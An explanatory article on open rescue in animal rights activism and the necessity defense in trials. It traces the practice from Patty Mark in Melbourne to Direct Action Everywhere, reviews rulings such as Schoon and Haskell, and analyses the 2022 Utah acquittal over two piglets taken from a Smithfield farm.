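# Open rescue and the necessity defense in animal liberation trials

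## What open rescue is and what the necessity defense requires

Open rescue is a form of animal rights activism in which activists enter a farm or laboratory without the owner's permission, film what they find, carry out some of the animals and publish the footage. They show their faces, give their names and accept prosecution. Patty Mark, an Australian campaigner, developed the practice in the early 1990s. Its best-known practitioners in the United States belong to Direct Action Everywhere (DxE), a network founded in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2013.

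Prosecutors usually respond with charges such as trespass, burglary or theft. The defendants have filmed themselves, so they seldom dispute what they did. Many plead necessity instead, arguing that an otherwise criminal act was justified because it prevented a greater harm and they had no lawful alternative. American courts accept that plea from a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a storm. Activists argue that a sick animal on a farm presents the same choice once the authorities have ignored reports about it. Prosecutors reply that a planned entry into a lawful business, with cameras running, is a protest. Jurors do not always weigh these accounts, because a judge first decides whether they may hear the defense.

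### How an open rescue proceeds

Preparation for an open rescue can take years. *The People v. Wayne Hansen Hsiung* (2026), a California Court of Appeal decision, describes it in unusual detail. Hsiung, DxE's co-founder, was appealing convictions over two poultry farms in Sonoma County. He and his colleagues began investigating one of them, Sunrise Farms, in July 2016, almost two years before the rescue. The farm kept about 800,000 hens. Hsiung entered several times through unlocked doors and photographed and filmed birds that looked sick, injured or unable to move. At the other farm, Reichardt Duck Farm, activists also requested public records.

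The activists then sought outside opinions. Sherstin Rosenberg, a veterinarian, watched the Sunrise footage and concluded that it showed severe overcrowding and birds too sick or injured to reach food and water easily. Hadar Aviram, a professor of criminal law, wrote an opinion that a person who removed sick animals from the farm should be able to plead necessity. The activists also took their complaints to the county sheriff and the district attorney, who did nothing. These steps help both the investigation and the later trial, where a defendant who pleads necessity has to show a real harm, a reasonable belief and the failure of lawful means.

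The activists then enter the facility with cameras. For example, several hundred people came to Sunrise on May 29, 2018. Some went into the barns, some locked themselves to machinery, and others held a candlelight vigil outside. Hsiung carried Aviram's opinion and referred one of the owners to it when told to leave. Other rescues involve only a few people. Inside, the activists pick out animals they judge to urgently need a veterinarian, usually a tiny fraction of the herd or flock. In 2017, they took two piglets from a Utah pig farm.

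The animals go to a veterinarian and then, if they live, to a sanctuary or a private home. The veterinarian treats each animal and records its condition. After DxE activists took a six-week-old pig from a Smithfield Foods farm in North Carolina in 2019, tests found pneumonia, anemia and an antibiotic-resistant staph infection. Activists may stream the whole event live, as they did at Sunrise, or release an edited film months later. Police sometimes make arrests on the spot, but the trial can come years later. The Sunrise case came to court in September 2023, more than five years after the entry.

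Farm owners describe the same events differently. The Sunrise owner told the activists as they walked past him that they were endangering his birds by bringing in disease. After an earlier DxE entry at an egg farm that supplied Costco, the supplier destroyed the birds, citing a risk of contamination, and a court ordered two organizers to pay $331,991 in restitution. The organizers maintain that they never entered the barn where those birds were kept. Smithfield has accused DxE of manipulating its footage. These disputes matter because the necessity defense requires weighing the damage the rescuers did against the harm they prevented.

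### From Melbourne to Berkeley

Mark founded Animal Liberation Victoria in Melbourne in 1978, and for its first years the group petitioned, marched and lobbied the agriculture department. In 1993, she received a call about the treatment of hens at a battery farm, Alpine Poultry. In 2019, she told the Parliament of Victoria that her group brought out 21 hens from the farm, including a crippled one they called Jackie, and that the broadcaster Derryn Hinch ran the story nationally. People have since called this the first open rescue. Mark later organized or joined hundreds more. Mark (2023) recalled in *Open Rescues Began in 1994* that the group carried out over 30 at a single egg farm in the town of Meredith, and that she served two short prison terms.

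According to United Poultry Concerns' *Open Rescues* (2015), Mark's strategy reached American activists through a forum that a chicken advocacy group held in Machipongo, Virginia, in June 1999. She showed a film of an open rescue alongside one of a clandestine raid, and several American groups took up her approach in the following years. The practice then lapsed in the United States for about a decade. In New Zealand, a group formed in 2006 and took 20 hens from a farm in Foxton. Its spokesman, Mark Eden, told a jury that he had meant to relieve suffering, not to steal. The jury convicted him of burglary, and he received 150 hours of community service.

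DxE began with protests inside restaurants and grocery stores. In January 2015, it revived open rescue in America with a 19-minute film from an egg farm in Petaluma, California. The farm supplied Whole Foods and carried a "Certified Humane" label. The activists had removed one collapsed hen, and they built a campaign around her recovery. Animal Liberation Victoria (2024) counts DxE among the groups that Mark inspired and quotes Hsiung praising her early rescues.

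The older model was the masked raid, which the public associates with the Animal Liberation Front. Raiders come at night, hide their identities, take animals or wreck equipment, and may send an anonymous statement afterwards. Open rescuers gave up the mask partly for the audience. The Unbound Project's *Fierce and Fearless*, a profile of Mark, explains that visible rescuers change how people talk about animal liberation; viewers see someone handling a bird with care instead of a figure in a balaclava. Going unmasked also changes the trial. Much of the case against a masked raider is about who was there, but open rescuers have already identified themselves on film and given the prosecution its best evidence, so the remaining dispute is about justification and intent.

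Some activists want to be prosecuted. *Voluntary Prosecution and the Case of Animal Rescue* (Marceau, Hsiung and Seitz, 2024), published in the Harvard Law Review's online forum, presents open rescue as a case of deliberately inviting a criminal charge. In "The Harvard Law Review Just Published Our Defense Of Open Rescue", a post in his newsletter The Simple Heart, Hsiung called voluntary prosecution a simple solution with a long history. A trial gives activists a public hearing, the power to summon farm managers as witnesses, and a jury of ordinary people. DxE also hopes to establish a legal "right to rescue."

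The last of these hopes is the hardest to achieve by winning at trial, because an acquittal binds no other court. Appeal courts set precedent, and they mostly hear cases in which the defendant lost, since American prosecutors cannot appeal a not-guilty verdict. Prosecutors can also drop the charges before trial. In Iowa, the DxE activist Matt Johnson wanted a trial so that he could challenge the state's laws against undercover filming on farms. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2022, after his lawyers had subpoenaed executives of the pig company.

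### The choice of evils

Criminal laws are written for ordinary situations, and the necessity defense is meant for cases where obeying one would do more harm than breaking it. Thomas Morawetz's encyclopedia article *Justification* gives the examples of a driver who runs a stop light with a desperately ill passenger and a firefighter who destroys a private building to make a firebreak. The word "necessity" is slightly misleading, because these people have a choice and deliberately take the lesser evil. For that reason, lawyers class necessity as a justification. They class duress as an excuse, because the act was wrong but a threat had overwhelmed the person who did it. The distinction matters to activists who work in teams, because under a justification those who helped are blameless too.

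California has no statute on the subject. Its courts built the defense case by case, and trial judges read jurors a standard text, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). Defendants must prove that they:

1. acted in an emergency to prevent a significant bodily harm or evil to themselves or someone else;
2. had no adequate legal alternative;
3. did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided;
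4. actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm;
5. held a belief that a reasonable person would have shared in the circumstances;
6. did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

For the defense to succeed, defendants must show that each of the six requirements is more likely met than not. This is a lighter burden than the prosecution's, which is to prove the crime beyond a reasonable doubt.

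To see how the items work, suppose a woman crossing a supermarket parking lot in July sees a dog collapsed on the back seat of a locked car with its windows shut. She calls the police, who tell her an officer is forty minutes away. She has the store page the owner, but nobody comes. She breaks a side window, carries the dog into the shade, gives it water and waits. The owner complains, and a prosecutor charges her with vandalism.

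This was plainly an emergency, since the dog could have died within minutes and she had no warning of the danger. It is unclear whether the dog counts as "someone else", because neither the California Supreme Court nor the California Court of Appeal has decided whether harm to an animal can count. She had no adequate legal alternative, because she tried two and neither would have worked in time. If a police officer had been standing at the store entrance, she would not have met this requirement. She created no greater danger, since breaking a window is less serious than letting a dog die. She believed that she had to act, and her belief was reasonable given the heat and the dog's condition. Sincerely believing the same about a dog asleep in an open car on a cool evening would not be enough, because that belief would be unreasonable. Finally, she did not cause the emergency. She could not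 rely on the defense if she were a dog-sitter who had locked the dog in the car herself and lost the key.

Someone who breaks into a car to save an animal in California would hardly need the necessity defense. Since 2017, a section of the state's Penal Code has protected people who do this, provided that they call the authorities first and stay until help comes. No similar section protects a stranger who carries a sick hen out of a barn.

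In a different case, the dog lives in a fenced yard and has had an untreated tumor for months. The woman films it over several weeks, writes to the sheriff, pays a veterinarian to review the film, consults a lawyer, and picks a Saturday when six friends can come. This dog may be suffering more than the one in the car, and the woman's good faith is easier to prove because she has written evidence of it. But during those weeks she could have gone to court or back to the sheriff, and setting a date in advance makes it hard to argue that there was an emergency. This is the central difficulty for open rescue, and it is why Hsiung's necessity claim failed in 2026.

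### Imminence and the Model Penal Code

Imminence means the harm is about to happen, leaving no time for lawful remedies. Whether the necessity defense requires imminence depends on where the trial takes place. Schwartz observes in the University of Chicago Law Review that no single definition of necessity applies across the United States.

The most generous well-known version of the necessity defense is section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute wrote as a model for state legislatures and which has no force until a state adopts it. Section 3.02 allows people to do what they believe necessary to avoid an evil to themselves or another if that evil is greater than the one the broken law exists to prevent. No other law may already provide an exception or defense for the specific situation, and it must not plainly appear that the legislature meant to exclude the justification.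 The section does not mention an emergency or imminent harm, and the treatise section in vLex's *Model Penal Code* confirms that this was a deliberate rejection of the older common-law rule. The drafters also allowed harm to property or economic interests to count, and the danger to come from people as well as natural forces. People who carelessly brought about the emergency lose the defense only against charges of recklessness or negligence.

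This helps a rescuer less than it appears to. A slow harm such as untreated disease can qualify, but an act is hardly "necessary" if a phone call or a lawsuit would have prevented the harm, and when there is plenty of time a prosecutor can nearly always name a lawful step the defendant skipped. Some states have also restored the imminence requirement. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils* section follows the model nearly word for word but requires an "imminent harm or evil." New York requires that the act be an emergency measure to avoid an injury that is about to occur, and that the need to avoid the injury clearly outweigh the harm the broken law is meant to prevent. The *Pennsylvania Crimes Code* keeps the model's wording without imminence, but in 1985 the state's supreme court read a requirement of clear and imminent harm into it, in a case about trespassers at a nuclear power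 plant.

The condition about the legislature's purpose also matters for farms, because courts refuse the defense where lawmakers have already weighed the harm in question. California courts, for example, deny it to people who obstruct abortion clinics, because abortion was a constitutional right when the courts settled the point. A prosecutor can similarly argue that a state that licenses and regulates large farms has accepted how they keep animals. Activists answer that every state also has a law against cruelty, and that the legislature cannot have approved what it made a crime. Which argument is stronger depends on the farm. A cruelty law more easily covers an animal starving because a worker forgot it than one suffering in equipment that the whole industry uses.

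### What the judge decides before the jury hears anything

A defendant who wants to plead necessity usually has to make an offer of proof. This is a summary, in writing or aloud in court, of the evidence the defense would present, including who would testify, what they would say, and which films and documents it would introduce. Often the prosecutor has already asked the judge to bar the necessity defense, and the offer is the defendant's reply.

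According to the notes to the Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, a model instruction for federal trials in the western states, the judge reads the offer of proof in the way most favorable to the defendant and asks whether it would establish every element. Under California's similar test, the judge must give the instruction if the defendant asks for it and the evidence, if believed, would let a reasonable jury find necessity more likely than not. Under either test, the judge is not supposed to decide whether the evidence is true.

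If the judge accepts the offer, the witnesses testify and the judge includes necessity in the jury instructions, which state the law that jurors must apply. If the judge rejects it, jurors receive no instruction on necessity and often don't get the evidence for it either, since the judge can exclude the veterinarian's testimony and the footage of sick animals as irrelevant to a trespass. Jurors may then see only part of the film that the activists made for the public, or none of it.

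The rule has been harder to satisfy in protest cases than it sounds. A judge can accept every fact in the offer and still hold that, as a matter of law, those facts do not establish an emergency or do not rule out lawful alternatives. Both are questions of degree, which juries normally settle. Judges who exclude the defense do not want to try government policy in a criminal court, and they fear that a defense made for fires and shipwrecks will become too broad. Some judges accept the counterargument that defendants have a constitutional right to put their case to a jury.

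### Direct and indirect disobedience

The best-known ruling against protesters is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Schoon* (1991). On December 4, 1989, thirty people entered the IRS office in Tucson, Arizona. They chanted against the use of tax money in El Salvador's civil war, splashed fake blood on the counters and walls, and ignored an officer's orders to leave. At a trial without a jury, three of them offered testimony about the killings in El Salvador. The judge accepted that their motives were purely humanitarian but excluded the necessity defense.

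Under federal law in that circuit, the necessity defense had four elements: a choice of the lesser evil, imminent harm, a direct causal link between the act and the prevention of the harm, and no legal alternative. The appeal judges could have upheld the convictions by finding one of these missing, but they went further and distinguished two kinds of civil disobedience. In direct disobedience, people break the law they object to, or physically prevent a law from being carried out in a particular case where it would cause a definite harm. The court gives the example of Black students who sat down at whites-only lunch counters, and it also imagines protesters blocking the delivery of a carcinogen that a city has ordered to be put in its water. In indirect disobedience, people break some other law, such as a trespass rule, to draw attention to a policy. The court held that indirect disobedience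 can never qualify as necessity.

The court based its reasoning on three of the elements. The mere existence of a lawfully adopted policy is not a harm that a court can recognize, so there is no harm to weigh against that of the illegal act. Unlike a firebreak, which stops a fire directly, the illegal act does not itself end the harm, because Congress would still have to change its mind. And because Congress could always do so, lobbying is always a legal alternative, however poor its chances. The judges deliberately did not rely on imminence, since they thought that an indirect protest might well concern an imminent harm. They also suggested that the protesters' aim was "gaining notoriety for a cause." Judge Ferdinand Fernandez agreed with the result but did not think that circuit precedent allowed a complete ban, and he doubted that the defense rests only on weighing harms and benefits.

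Thirty years later a state court took a very different view. George Taylor, a clergyman in Spokane, Washington, had campaigned for years against trains carrying coal and oil through the city, writing to senators, petitioning officials, testifying on rail safety and working on a ballot initiative. On September 29, 2016, he protested on the tracks, and the state charged him with trespass and obstructing a train. The trial judge decided to allow his necessity defense after hearing from an ecologist on climate change, an analyst on the danger of derailments and a scholar of nonviolence on the effectiveness of civil disobedience. Prosecutors challenged the ruling before the trial, and two higher courts sided with them. The court of appeals reasoned that there are always reasonable legal alternatives to breaking a constitutional law.

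The Washington Supreme Court's *State of Washington ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court* (2021) rejected that reasoning. The justices pointed out that it would also make the hiker in the snowstorm guilty, since the hiker could have lobbied earlier for an exception to the trespass law. They held that an alternative must be effective to be reasonable. If defendants offer evidence that they tried the lawful route, had no time for it, or had a history of futile attempts, the jury decides whether they had a reasonable alternative. Taylor also did not have to show that he had reduced the danger, only that he was trying to. He did little harm himself, because he chose a time when no trains were due, warned the railroad and halted the yard for only 45 minutes.

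The two rulings differ most on futility. A record of failed petitions does not help a protester under *Schoon*, but in Washington it gets the defense to the jury. Part of the difference comes from the law each court applied, since Washington's four elements do not include imminence. The Washington Supreme Court also decided only that jurors could hear Taylor's defense, not that they should accept it. Still, its ruling is more favorable to open rescuers, who nearly always have a record of unanswered complaints.

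Open rescue does not fall clearly on either side of the line in *Schoon*. A person who carries a dying hen to a veterinarian ends the harm to that hen without any further action by a legislature. In this respect the act resembles the firebreak. But rescuers are not protesting the trespass law they break, and they aim much of what surrounds the removal at the public, including the live stream, the vigil, and the timing of the Sunrise action for the last day of an animal rights conference. A prosecutor can describe all this as an indirect protest that uses a few birds to attract attention.

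The scale of the claimed harm makes the problem worse. If the defendants say they acted for all 800,000 hens, the balance of harms seems to favor them overwhelmingly, but removing a handful of birds did almost nothing for the rest. If they say they acted only for the birds they removed, cause and effect are clear, but the harm they prevented is much smaller. The narrower claim is better in law but less attractive for a campaign about the whole industry.

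### Intent, and the jury's power to acquit

A defendant who loses the necessity ruling may still contest intent, which is part of the charge. Necessity is a separate defense that can justify an acquittal even when every part of the charge is proven.

Crimes of general intent require only that the person meant to do the forbidden act. In California, refusing to leave private property after the owner has told you to go is a general intent crime, so someone who stays on purpose is guilty whatever the motive. Crimes of specific intent require a further purpose. For a different trespass offense in the same statute, the prosecution has to prove that the person entered the land in order to damage property or interfere with a lawful business. Theft ordinarily requires an intent to deprive the owner of the property permanently. Eden disputed specific intent in New Zealand when he pleaded that he had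 gone in to relieve suffering and not to steal.

The difference affects what jurors may hear. Evidence of why the defendant went into the barn has little bearing on a charge of refusing to leave, but it can be highly relevant to a charge that depends on purpose. A defendant facing the second kind of charge can also argue mistake of law, an honest but wrong belief that the act was lawful. This belief is not a defense to a crime of general intent, but it can defeat a charge of specific intent if it shows that the defendant lacked the required purpose. Prosecutors therefore take a risk when they choose the heavier charge, because having to prove more about the defendant's state of mind allows the defendant to say more about the animals.

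Jurors can also acquit through jury nullification, which means finding a defendant not guilty even though they think the charge was proved, because they believe a conviction would be unjust. Jurors in American criminal trials have this power, though no statute grants it, because they give a verdict without reasons and the prosecution cannot appeal an acquittal. The Supreme Court held in *Sparf v. United States* (1895) that jurors have a duty to take the law from the judge, and judges since then have generally refused to tell jurors about the power or let lawyers argue for its use. An open rescue defendant can describe a sick piglet to the jury, if the judge permits it, but cannot ask the jury to disregard the law of theft.

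Nullification is hard for outsiders to distinguish from an ordinary acquittal. Jurors who acquit an activist may have accepted the necessity defense, if the judge let them consider it, doubted that the prosecution proved intent, or thought the whole case unjust. The Utah jury that acquitted two DxE activists over the piglets in 2022 would have returned the same "not guilty" verdict for any of these reasons.

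## The Utah piglet trial of 2022

On October 8, 2022, a jury in St. George, Utah, acquitted Hsiung and another DxE activist, Paul Picklesimer, of burglary and theft. They had taken two sick piglets from a farm owned by Smithfield Foods, the largest pork producer in the United States. No jury had acquitted DxE activists before, and campaigners said the verdict established a legal "right to rescue." But the judge had barred the necessity defense, and the jurors who later gave interviews talked at length about whether the piglets were worth any money.

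### The farm, the film and the FBI

Circle Four Farms, near Milford in Beaver County, raises more than a million pigs a year. DxE went there to check whether Smithfield had kept its 2007 pledge to phase out gestation crates, metal stalls about two feet wide and seven feet long in which a pregnant sow cannot turn around. Hsiung told Democracy Now! that the company was supposed to have finished the phase-out two months before the activists came. On the night of March 7, 2017, he, Picklesimer and three others walked in through what he described as an open door. By his account, they found thousands of sows, all in crates.

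In another building, sows were nursing newborn litters. According to The Intercept's *Activists Acquitted in Trial for Taking Piglets From Smithfield Foods*, the activists found dead and rotting piglets there, along with two live ones. These two were barely a week old and weighed a fraction as much as their littermates. One, whom they named Lily, had a foot injury that kept her from reaching food. The other, Lizzie, had a face covered in blood from her mother's torn nipple. The activists took both to a veterinarian and then to a sanctuary in Colorado. Marceau and colleagues write that Smithfield did not notice the loss until the film came out.

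DxE released that film, an eleven-minute virtual-reality video titled "Operation Deathstar," in July 2017, and the New York Times ran a story on it. Smithfield replied that the footage looked heavily edited and perhaps staged. It also commissioned an outside audit, which it said had found no mistreatment. Hsiung later said that the defense had obtained the audit and that the auditor had objected to workers piling piglets three deep in a gas chamber.

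FBI agents then raided the Colorado sanctuary to look for the piglets. They brought veterinarians, who cut off a piece of Lizzie's ear for a DNA test, but left the animals there. Houdeschell (2025), in *Establishing (Non)Human Significance*, calls the search unsuccessful, although The Intercept identifies the tested pig as Lizzie. An agent later testified that about eight FBI agents had worked on the case and that he could not recall another theft of less than $100 that several agents had worked on. The defense obtained FBI documents in which an agent recorded Smithfield's concern about its reputation and client relationships.

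Federal prosecutors declined the case, as the Prindle Institute notes, but in May 2018 Utah charged Hsiung and Picklesimer with two counts of burglary, one for each building, and one count of theft. The state also charged them with a "pattern of unlawful activity" but later dropped that count for lack of evidence. Prosecutors did not charge them for filming. Utah had a law against recording on farms without permission at the time of the entry, but a federal judge struck it down in July 2017.

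The other three activists took plea deals, which according to The New Republic prevented them from publicly disparaging Smithfield. Hsiung and Picklesimer turned down offers that would have spared them jail because they wanted a trial. At the start of the trial, they faced up to five years on each burglary count and six months for the theft. The judge dismissed one burglary count partway through, which reduced the maximum sentence to five and a half years.

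### What the judge excluded

Judge Jeffrey Wilcox made the most important rulings before the trial began. At a hearing in February 2022, he refused to admit the activists' film of the farm, according to KSL's *Judge says video taken at Utah pig farm will not be allowed*. Janise Macanas, an assistant attorney general, had argued that the activists made the film to horrify an audience, and that the farm's general condition had no bearing on any element of burglary or theft. Hsiung's lawyer, Elizabeth Hunt, answered that the film showed he intended to expose the farm and not simply to steal pigs, and that excluding it took away his constitutional right to defend himself. Wilcox sided with the state because he thought the condition of the two piglets was at issue but the condition of the farm was not. He added that he expected a higher Utah court to address the inhumane treatment of animals eventually,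 in another case.

Wilcox also barred the necessity defense. Sullivan (2025), in *Desperate Times and Desperate Measures*, reports that this was apparently because the defense did not exist in Utah law. If that was the reason, no evidence the defendants offered could have made the defense available.

Wilcox also excluded evidence about the activists' motives because, in his view, the case concerned burglary and not animal rights. There is a good argument for this, since a man who steals bread to feed his children still intends to steal it, and his reasons belong at sentencing. But burglary and theft are crimes of specific intent, and jurors could hardly judge what these two men intended without knowing why they were in the barn. Houdeschell argues that evidence of cruelty is relevant in rescue trials for a similar reason, and that judges who exclude it undermine the defendant's constitutional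 right to present a complete defense.

The jury did hear evidence about the piglets' health, because the state claimed that they had monetary value. Wilcox allowed only images that related directly to the two animals. He ordered the defense to cut in half a photograph of one piglet so that jurors would not see the mother's bloody teat. He also stopped Picklesimer's lawyer, Mary Corporon, from calling the farm "industrial." When Hsiung tried to ask a Smithfield manager whether piglets in the company's dumpsters had value too, Wilcox told him not to mention it again.

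Wilcox had, however, granted one major defense request and moved the trial out of Beaver County. Smithfield had announced in June 2022 that it would cut its operations there to a third, which threatened the jobs of a quarter of the county's workers, and the defense feared that local jurors would blame the activists. Wilcox was concerned about the small jury pool and heavy news coverage. The trial took place before a jury of eight in St. George, a larger city in Washington County.

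### What two sick piglets were worth

Jury selection took up the first two days. In his opening statement, Hsiung, a lawyer who represented himself, told the jurors that he would describe exactly what he had done, against the advice of nearly every attorney he had consulted. This left the jury with two main questions. The first was whether the defendants had entered the building intending to steal, which the burglary charge required. The second was whether the piglets had any value, because the jury instructions did not allow a conviction if they had none.

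Dean Taylor, Utah's state veterinarian, testified for the state that each piglet was worth $42.20, based on a U.S. Department of Agriculture price chart. Sherstin Rosenberg, the veterinarian who had also reviewed DxE's footage from Sunrise Farms, testified for the defense that the figure did not apply to these piglets. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Animal rights activists found not guilty on all charges*, she explained that the chart covers weaned pigs of 10 to 12 pounds. Lily and Lizzie were much smaller, still depended on their mothers, and would each have needed hundreds of dollars of treatment to live. They also had diarrhea, almost certainly from an infection, which they could have spread to other pigs.

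Taylor returned on Friday and testified that Rosenberg had exaggerated the piglets' condition and that Smithfield could have treated them for far less money. Hsiung asked how likely that was when the farm had one or two veterinarians, each responsible for about 1,600 pigs a day. Taylor had already confirmed that about 15 percent of piglets in the industry die before or around weaning.

The defense's argument that the piglets had no value is stronger in some forms than in others. If Smithfield had meant to treat them, a bill of several hundred dollars would have exceeded the $42.20 each animal was worth. But the defense also maintained that Smithfield would never have treated them, so there would have been no bill. If an untreated piglet had a one in twenty chance of surviving, it would still be worth about $2.11 to its owner on average. However, the piglets were infected, and a piglet that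 makes others sick can easily cost its owner more than $2.11. The jurors did not have to calculate this, because the state had to prove value beyond a reasonable doubt, and it was enough for them to doubt that the piglets were worth anything.

As evidence of intent, the state had Hsiung's statement on camera, before going in, that the group would take an animal if they found one they could take. The defense emphasized the "if," though a prosecutor could fairly reply that a man who enters a house meaning to take any jewelry he finds is still a burglar. Hsiung said the group only took animals that needed medical care. In testimony quoted by Lady Freethinker, he told the jurors that "we never intended to take something of value to Smithfield." This tied intent to value, since people who believe an animal is worthless to its owner are not trying to take anything of value. When Macanas suggested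 that rescue was really just taking, Hsiung compared it to getting a dog out of a hot car.

The defense also called Rick Pitman, a turkey farmer whose farm DxE had exposed in 2018. Pitman said he saw a difference between someone who steals a turkey or damages his property and someone who tries to rescue a suffering turkey.

In closing arguments, Beaver County attorney Von Christiansen asked the jurors to imagine a shopper who decides to "rescue" a dented can from a grocery store. He also argued that Picklesimer had been essential to the crime because he shot a film that helped DxE raise $50,000 that year. Corporon replied that Picklesimer could not have planned to carry off a squirming pig while holding an enormous camera. She said the state could have charged him with a lesser crime such as trespassing but had chosen burglary and theft, and that the piglets had no value in any case. Hsiung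 asked for a "decision of conscience." The next day, the jury acquitted both men on all charges.

Corporon's point about trespassing matters when comparing this case with others. Sullivan describes the earlier prosecution of Adam Durand, who filmed himself taking eleven hens from an egg farm in upstate New York. The court refused him a necessity defense, and he was cleared of the theft-related charges but convicted of trespass. He received a one-year sentence, which an appeal court later cut short on unrelated grounds. The Utah jurors had no lesser charge to fall back on, so once they doubted the theft, they could not convict the defendants for going in, even though the defendants openly admitted it.

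### Interviews with five jurors

Five of the eight jurors in St. George agreed to interviews. Justin Marceau, the University of Denver animal law professor who co-wrote the essay on voluntary prosecution, designed and conducted them. He shared the data with Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates. Its analysts looked for common themes in the transcripts but did not examine the trial testimony or exhibits.

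Faunalytics' *Jurors’ Reflections On The Smithfield Piglet Rescue Trial* gives the piglets' lack of monetary value as one of two main reasons for the verdict. The jurors were at first reluctant to call the piglets worthless, because they thought living beings had a worth of their own, but they decided that the theft charge depended only on monetary value. After counting the cost of veterinary care, they put the piglets' value to Smithfield below zero. A juror whom Houdeschell quotes from the transcripts said that "it came down to did the piglets have value," and that many on the jury were angry that the state had not supplied better evidence of it.

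The other reason was intent. The jurors took Hsiung's "if" to mean that the two men did not know, when they entered the farm, whether they would be able to take piglets. One juror said a pattern of earlier rescues might have changed the jury's mind. DxE has such a pattern. In a part of the film the jury never saw, an activist says "we always rescue at least one animal." The defense had fought to show the jury the film, but this line could have damaged its case on burglary.

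The prosecutors also hurt their case by seeming condescending to the jurors. Marceau and colleagues report that some jurors felt manipulated or even lied to because of the constant objections, the cut photograph and the refusal to show the film. One called the comparison with a dented can ludicrous. All five said they had become more receptive to animal welfare, and one had stopped eating ham. But only two mentioned a right to rescue, and none described it as critical.

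This evidence has limits. Three jurors did not take part, and since the verdict had to be unanimous, any of them could have had a decisive reason that the other five never mentioned. The five who took part were volunteers who spoke after activists had celebrated the verdict, and at least some of them had read about the case online by then. Their interviewer was a sympathetic scholar who later published with one of the men they had acquitted. None of this suggests that the jurors were dishonest, but people who know how a decision turned out and who approved of it tend to remember it as tidier than it was. In Simple Heart's *What I Learned from the Smithfield Jury*, Hsiung himself repeats social scientists' warning that self-reports are the least reliable form of evidence.

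The analysis also contains a legal mistake. Faunalytics writes that the state had to show a value of more than $1,500 for a felony theft, but the theft charge in this case was a misdemeanor. The error does not affect the jurors' statements, but it makes the study less reliable on the law they were applying.

Five interviews of this kind can show that some jurors understood the argument about value, discussed it and considered it decisive, but not how the jury would have voted without it.

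### Explaining the verdict

The simplest explanation is that the jurors thought the state had not proved its case. This fits what they said, including some details they had little reason to invent. A jury looking for a pretext would probably not have hesitated over whether it could call a piglet worthless. A juror who had simply sided with the activists would also be unlikely to volunteer that a history of similar rescues might have led to a conviction. The jurors also recalled thinking at the start of the trial that the defendants were obviously guilty.

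The effect of sympathy on the verdict is harder to isolate. The jurors had seen Lizzie's bloodied face, and Hsiung told Democracy Now! that he could see they were horrified. But in December 2021, a North Carolina jury convicted him of two felonies for taking a baby goat, after hearing conflicting evidence about whether the goat was sick. The comparison is rough because the cases were tried under different state laws, but it suggests that a young animal and a sincere defendant are not enough to win an acquittal.

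Marceau and colleagues put more weight on anger at the prosecution. In their reading of the interviews, the state's aggressive tactics backfired by making the jurors feel that the wrong people were on trial. This is plausible, and Picklesimer likewise thought that suppressing the film had helped the defense, because it made the jurors feel that the court was treating them like babies. But one co-author was a defendant, another conducted the interviews, and their theory of voluntary prosecution predicts this kind of backlash. Anger at the prosecution is also compatible with doubt about the piglets' value, since a juror who distrusts a prosecutor is less likely to accept the prosecutor's figure of $42.20.

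Nullification has the least support as an explanation for the acquittal. Hsiung came close to asking for it when he told the jurors that he did not want an acquittal on a technicality and said, "I want you to acquit us as a matter of conscience." But the jurors in the study said that they had relied on legal arguments. However, jurors swear to follow the judge's instructions, and few would readily tell a law professor that they had ignored them.

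Faunalytics raises a possibility that falls between these explanations, which is that the jurors may have accepted Hsiung's moral case first and then looked for a legal reason to acquit. Faunalytics' *Effective Legal Strategies For Defending Animal Activists*, which summarizes a law review article that drew on a panel discussion with seven of the jurors, similarly concludes that the focus on value gave them a legal way to vote their conscience. The interviews cannot rule this out, because jurors who reasoned their way to doubt and jurors who went looking for it would give the same account afterwards. In either case, the argument about value was important because without it, a sympathetic juror would have had to disregard the judge's instructions openly, in front of seven others.

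### Why the acquittal set no precedent

Before the trial, The New Republic reported that the defendants wanted a landmark precedent that would make the law take a farm animal's suffering into account. Afterwards, Common Dreams (2022) called the verdict "a landmark decision establishing the legal 'right to rescue'" animals in distress. In a Facebook post quoted by Gephardt Daily, DxE said the jury had "set a powerful precedent."

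The acquittal of Hsiung and Picklesimer set no precedent. A precedent is a ruling on a legal question that later courts must follow or at least consider, because a judge has written down what the rule is and why it applies. *Jury Nullification as a Defense Strategy* (Conrad, 2022) explains that a criminal jury returns only a general verdict of guilty or not guilty, and that the state cannot charge an acquitted defendant again for the same offense. The bar on a second prosecution protects Hsiung and Picklesimer from another trial over Lily and Lizzie. It would not protect them if they took another piglet, and it does not protect anyone else. The St. George jury decided only that the state had failed to prove these charges about these two animals, so another jury could hear very similar evidence and convict.

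The acquittal kept the case from reaching an appeal court, which could have made a rule on necessity. Hunt had said that she would appeal Wilcox's rulings on the evidence, and if Hsiung had been convicted, he could have asked a higher court to decide whether Utah recognizes the necessity defense and whether it can cover an animal. After the acquittal, he had nothing to appeal and the state could not appeal. Hsiung eventually obtained an appeal court's decision on necessity in California in 2026, after a jury convicted him there.

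Even with written reasons, the verdict would have done little to support a right to rescue, because the winning argument was nearly the opposite of necessity. A defendant who pleads necessity admits that the owner suffered a loss and argues that saving the animal mattered more, whereas the defense in Utah argued that Smithfield had lost nothing. Both arguments became stronger the sicker the piglets were, but the argument from value works only if the animal is worthless to its owner, so it would not protect someone who took a healthy sow from a gestation crate, however much she was suffering. Although the defense had argued that Lily and Lizzie had no value, Picklesimer described them as priceless outside the courthouse a few hours after the verdict.

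The verdict could influence later cases even though it was not binding. Prosecutors may hesitate to bring a felony case over pigs worth $84.40, and defense lawyers can copy the argument. Five months later, a jury in Merced, California, acquitted two more DxE activists. The judge had refused to allow a necessity defense, however, and the defendants could not use the Utah verdict as precedent to challenge that decision.

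### Utah changes its theft law

Within months of the acquittal, Carl Albrecht, a Republican who represents Beaver County in the Utah House, introduced a bill in direct response to it, according to FOX 13 News' *Bill would remove defense in animal welfare cases*. Albrecht wanted to ensure that no future jury would receive the instruction about value, St. George News (2023) reported. Christiansen, who had lost the case, testified for the bill at a committee hearing in January 2023. Picklesimer testified against it by video link, saying it would take the decision away from juries.

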